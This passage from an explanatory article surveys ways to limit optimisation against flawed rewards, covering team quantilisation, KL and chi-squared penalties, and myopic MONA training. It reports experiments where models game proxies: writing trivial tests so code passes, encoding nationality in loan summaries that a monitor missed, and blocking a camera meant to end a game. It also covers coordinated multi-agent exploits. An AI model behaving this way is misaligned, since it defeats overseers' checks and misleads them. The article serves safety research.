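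The bound becomes much weaker when the members of a team quantilise separately. This is a derivation from the definition, not an experimental result. Suppose that $n$ agents have independent base policies and each picks from its own best fraction $q$. Each agent can make an action up to $1/q$ times more likely, so the team can make a combination of actions up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^n$$

times more likely. With $q = 0.1$ and five agents, the limit on expected harm is 100,000 times the base policy's, instead of 10 times.

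If each agent's harm depends only on its own action, the limit on total harm stays at 10. The larger figure matters for joint exploits, which need several agents to act together. In the litter game, the exploit works only if A drops litter and B follows. Suppose that under the base policy A drops litter 10 per cent of the time and B independently follows 10 per cent of the time. The table compares several ways of choosing, with $q = 0.1$.

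| How the robots choose | Exploit used | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Separately, each expecting the other to follow the base policy | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Separately, each expecting the other to join in | 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| From the best tenth of joint actions | 10% | 4.6 | 3.6 |

When the robots choose separately, the result depends on what each expects the other to do. If each expects ordinary behaviour, both work honestly, because dropping litter or following would lower the reward. If each has learned to expect the exploit, both choose it every time, which is 100 times as often as under the base policy. Choosing from joint actions restores the limit of 10 times the base policy's rate.

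Joint quantilisation needs something that can rank whole combinations of actions and assign each agent its part. For example, a central program could generate 100 complete team plans from the base policy and pick one at random from the ten with the highest scores. Without such a program, designers can keep the team's limit at 10 only by making each agent much less selective. Each agent would have to choose from the best 63 per cent of its actions in a team of five, and from the best 98 per cent in a team of 100, which leaves almost no optimisation.

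The same problem arises when one agent quantilises each of five successive decisions separately, since the limit for the whole sequence is also 100,000. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. A central program would therefore need to choose among complete plans rather than single moves.

### Penalties for leaving the base policy

For language models, the usual limit is a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy and its base policy. If $U$ is the proxy reward, training maximises

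$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ is the base policy and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. The hope is that the reward model is accurate for answers like those it learned from, so a policy that stays near the base policy will have little chance to exploit its errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting KL divergence from the base policy can fail if the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but a true reward no better than the base policy's. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with a hugely inflated proxy reward.

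The table illustrates their proof. In each row, the policy earns an extreme score often enough to raise the average reward by about 10. The base policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Size of the extreme score | How often the policy earns it | KL divergence, heavy-tailed | KL divergence, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
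| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the penalty almost disappears as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme, but with light tails it stays at about 10, so a large enough $\beta$ deters the exploit. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

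Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in average reward, so the penalty would have outweighed the gain. A stronger search might find better sequences. Even where low-divergence exploits exist, training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow large.

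Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because errors may not be independent of the true reward. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as language models moved further from their base policies, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors tended to be bad.

The result matters for utilitarian rewards because a sum of independent heavy-tailed scores is also heavy-tailed. When such a sum is very large, the usual cause is one extreme score rather than many fairly high ones. Designers can rule out the catastrophic case by restricting each person's score to a range such as 0 to 10, but this has a drawback when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if its reward were the same for all large losses.

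KL limits also weaken in a team, by the same arithmetic as quantilisation, because the divergences of independent agents add up. An agent with a limit of 2.3 can always take an action that its base policy takes one time in ten, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Five such agents can have a total divergence of 11.5, enough to guarantee a combination of actions that would otherwise occur once in 100,000 attempts. Designers can limit the total instead, but a total of 2.3 shared equally among 100 agents gives each only 0.023. Or they can penalise the total by subtracting every agent's divergence from the shared reward. But a larger team may earn more from an exploit, so a penalty that deters five agents might not deter a hundred.

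### Limiting which situations the agents reach

A KL penalty on actions can also miss small changes that add up over time. In one simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in the policy's actions, but it eventually moves patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

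Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure (how often a policy takes each action in each situation). They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily. If $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy, it is

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}$$

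The method assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the base policy. If both rewards are in units of their standard deviations, then

$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and a policy gains 1 standard deviation of proxy reward. If its chi-squared divergence is 1, its true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

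They tested the method in five environments. In a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the roads with human drivers, and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway move faster but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In a pandemic simulation, the policy set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out their political cost. In a small grid world, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes but could stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. In another environment, they trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward.

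The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
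| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Both penalties prevented the disasters that came from optimising the proxy alone. The occupancy penalty also allowed a large improvement in glucose control, while the action penalty allowed none. For the language model, which writes a single answer to each prompt, limiting actions and limiting occupancy are the same, so the last row compares only the two kinds of divergence.

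These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers needed the true reward to identify. Designers who don't know the true reward could choose a worse one. But chi-squared penalties on occupancy tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so the choice may matter less for them.

Chi-squared divergence also handles many of the heavy-tailed errors that KL penalties can't. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness even when it measures occupancy. In the heavy-tailed column of the earlier table, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000 in the first row and 100 million in the second, so rarer and more extreme exploits would get larger penalties. This works only if the proxy reward has finite variance under the base policy, and rewards with the heaviest tails don't.

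The method also has to detect unfamiliar behaviour, so it trains a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that policies trained with the original method still reached situations the base policy never did, because this network had too little training. More training greatly reduced the problem.

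The same paper proposes optimising for the worst case. Its method searches for the policy with the highest minimum reward across all reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than the original method's and stayed competitive on the true reward. The improvement in worst-case reward is unsurprising, because that is what the new method optimises.

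A team would need one network that observes all its agents together. Separate networks for each robot in the litter game could miss the rare combination of dropping litter and following, because each behaviour looks fairly ordinary on its own. Separate limits on χ² divergence also weaken faster than separate limits on KL divergence as agents are added. For independent agents making a single decision, $1 + \chi^2$ multiplies across agents, so five agents with a χ² divergence of 1 each have a joint divergence of $2^5 - 1 = 31$.

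### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training looks. Some exploits need a plan, in which an early action earns nothing by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early action because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

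$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing the outcome. An agent can therefore still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this reward the agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, though it has one to manipulate the overseer's approval.

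In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well but failed better tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower but wrote better code.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor looking for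 mentions of nationality almost never flagged these summaries. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and its score was roughly the best possible without that information.

The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. It could earn a second reward by first blocking the camera that was supposed to end the game. Agents were more likely to learn this trick when they were trained to optimise reward over a longer horizon. Karwowski and colleagues similarly found that reversals were less severe in short-sighted agents.

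MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still have written the expected answers into its code. Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

### Plans that several agents carry out

Whether MONA works against a plan shared among agents depends on what each agent is rewarded for. Suppose one agent writes the loan summary and another makes the decision. If the first agent is rewarded only for the overseer's approval of its summary, it gains nothing by hiding the applicant's nationality in it. If both agents share a reward for the final decision, the first agent does gain, even if it is never rewarded for its own later actions.

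Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes close to this case. They based each summary's approval on the loan decision that a second model made from it. The second model was frozen, so it could not learn a code, but the first model still learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model's decisions came to depend on it. Short-sighted training didn't prevent a plan that relied on another agent, because the approval depended on the outcome.

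In a team, then, designers would need to stop credit from passing between agents as well as from later steps to earlier ones. This is an inference from the incentives, because the experiments didn't train a team. Designers would have to give up much of the shared reward, because each agent would earn the overseer's approval instead of a share of the team's eventual success.

Even this would not prevent exploits in which agents act at the same time. If A drops litter in one step and B collects it in the next, MONA removes A's incentive, because an overseer has no reason to approve of dropping litter. But if both happen within one step, both robots receive the reward in that same step. An overseer might prevent this by judging their joint action, but that becomes difficult when an orchestrator has 100 sub-agents working in parallel.

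### What the limits cost

The main objection to all these methods is that they also prevent good behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general limit on optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it would restrict an agent's planning and actions everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. The paper is more favourable to short-sighted training, which need not reduce performance on short tasks. But MONA can also prevent good actions. The Go program AlphaGo once played a brilliant move that top players initially took for a blunder, and an overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it.

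Part of this objection depends on measuring performance by the proxy. In the programming experiment, MONA lowered the score but improved the code. The occupancy penalty gave a higher true reward than unrestricted optimisation in all five environments. The objection is stronger where the proxy is nearly right, as in Go, because limiting optimisation then loses real value and adds little safety. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where it is essential that true reward does not fall. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems available then, because developers could still find and fix most exploits.

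Quantilisation and the penalties also need a safe base policy, and *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. The limit on harm is only a multiple of the harm the base policy already does. In Thaman's benchmark, language models used an exploit in 6.5 per cent of runs without precautions. If those runs had the highest scores, a quantiliser choosing from the best tenth would use an exploit 65 per cent of the time. With the precautions that reduced the rate to 0.8 per cent, it would do so 8 per cent of the time. Limits on optimisation therefore work much better when designers have already removed the easy exploits.

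The base policy doesn't have to be especially good at the task. The base policies in *Correlated Proxies* were mediocre, and training improved on all of them. But the guarantee doesn't cover any improvement that depends on something the base policy never does, however beneficial it would be.

A team needs a base policy for its joint behaviour, but designers are unlikely to have records of 100 AI agents working together safely. They could instead use 100 copies of a trusted agent, each acting independently. Coordinated exploits would then be extremely rare under the base policy, so a joint limit would keep them rare. But useful coordination would be just as rare, and the same limit would make it hard to learn.
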